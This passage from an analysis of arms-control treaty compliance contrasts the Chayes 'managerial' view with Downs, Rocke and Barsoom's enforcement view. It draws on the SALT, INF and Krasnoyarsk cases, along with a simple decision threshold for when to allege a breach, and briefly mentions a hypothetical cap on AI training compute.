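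On this view, the main remedies are talk, technical help and openness. Chayes and Chayes wanted parties to aim for an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, not a perfect one. SALT II included some elements of this approach. Its Article XVII directed the SCC to consider situations "which may be considered ambiguous" and the unintended impeding of verification.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that good compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They imagined a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras make few mistakes even after a 75% cut in them. She has overlooked that the orchestras switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect someone to break.

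One measure of a treaty's "depth" is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In one model that uses this measure, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by abandoning the deal for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent punishment sustains a cut of only about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper arms cuts plausibly require longer punishment too.

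Downs later wrote in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that his opponents considered formal enforcement "almost irrelevant". That is a little unfair to the Chayeses, who presented a tendency to comply as a working assumption and admitted that it would fail in some cases.

The arms cases don't settle the debate. Moscow's delay in dismantling 41 launchers looks like a problem of capacity, and the SS-19 case looks like one of ambiguity. Krasnoyarsk fits neither explanation, because the treaty text was clear and the Soviet advocates of violating it still won the argument. Moscow gave way after six years, while Washington was refusing to sign a new strategic arms treaty. This suggests that pressure helped, although Gorbachev's wider change of policy must have helped too.

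Some evidence fits both theories. The INF Treaty was deep, since it abolished a whole class of missiles, and the 9M729 missile program seems to have begun after inspections ended in 2001. Downs and his colleagues could blame the program on weak enforcement. The Chayeses thought a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, so they could blame it on the end of inspections.

When a country stops a disputed activity after a complaint, its reason can still be unclear. Heritage recorded that the Soviets stopped using an air-defence radar during missile tests soon after the United States complained. The complaint may have persuaded them, but they had run more than a dozen such tests by then, and Heritage thought they already had the data they wanted.

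A treaty's depth can help an analyst set the starting estimate of how likely cheating is. If the treaty bans only what a state had little interest in doing, cheating is unlikely and an odd signal probably has an innocent cause. A starting estimate of 5% may be too low if the treaty bans something valuable. A ban on AI training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be very deep, because developers already train far larger models.

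### The cost of excusing a real breach

Demanding certainty before alleging a breach can help a country that is cheating. McClure reminded the Senate that in the 1930s Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles while the British government avoided saying so. He quoted Winston Churchill's explanation that a foreign secretary who made the charge would immediately have had to prove it. Churchill also complained that Germany had turned the 10,000-ton ships it was allowed into 26,000-ton ships without the Admiralty noticing.

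Delay can do the same damage. According to Humphrey, three questions about SALT I took seven years, three years and two and a half years to resolve after detection, and the United States ended up accepting what the Soviets had done in every significant case. Some of the conduct he counted was lawful, but a state that waits that long to respond to a real breach may face a finished weapon. Under Article 45 of the United Nations convention, a state can also lose the right to end a treaty over a breach if it knows the facts and by its conduct accepts that the treaty continues.

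How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let M be the cost of letting a real breach pass and F the cost of acting against an innocent state. If acting would prevent the whole of M, it is worthwhile when the chance of a breach exceeds:

F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a breach is five times as bad as making a false accusation, the threshold for acting is a 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, chance of a breach, so a single weak sign would be just enough. If acting means leaving a treaty, and losing it by mistake would be three times as bad as tolerating the breach, the threshold is 75%. Asking a private question does perhaps a twentieth as much harm as missing a breach, so it is worth doing at about 5%. The true threshold is somewhat higher, though still low, because a question won't undo a breach by itself.

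Milburn and Watman described a range of responses between silence and withdrawal. A government could warn the other side that it was watching, ask for consultations, demand that the other side correct the problem or show there was none, or threaten a matching breach limited to the same kind of weapon. It can also put its objection in writing each time. This takes almost no effort and makes it much harder to claim later that the government had accepted the breach.
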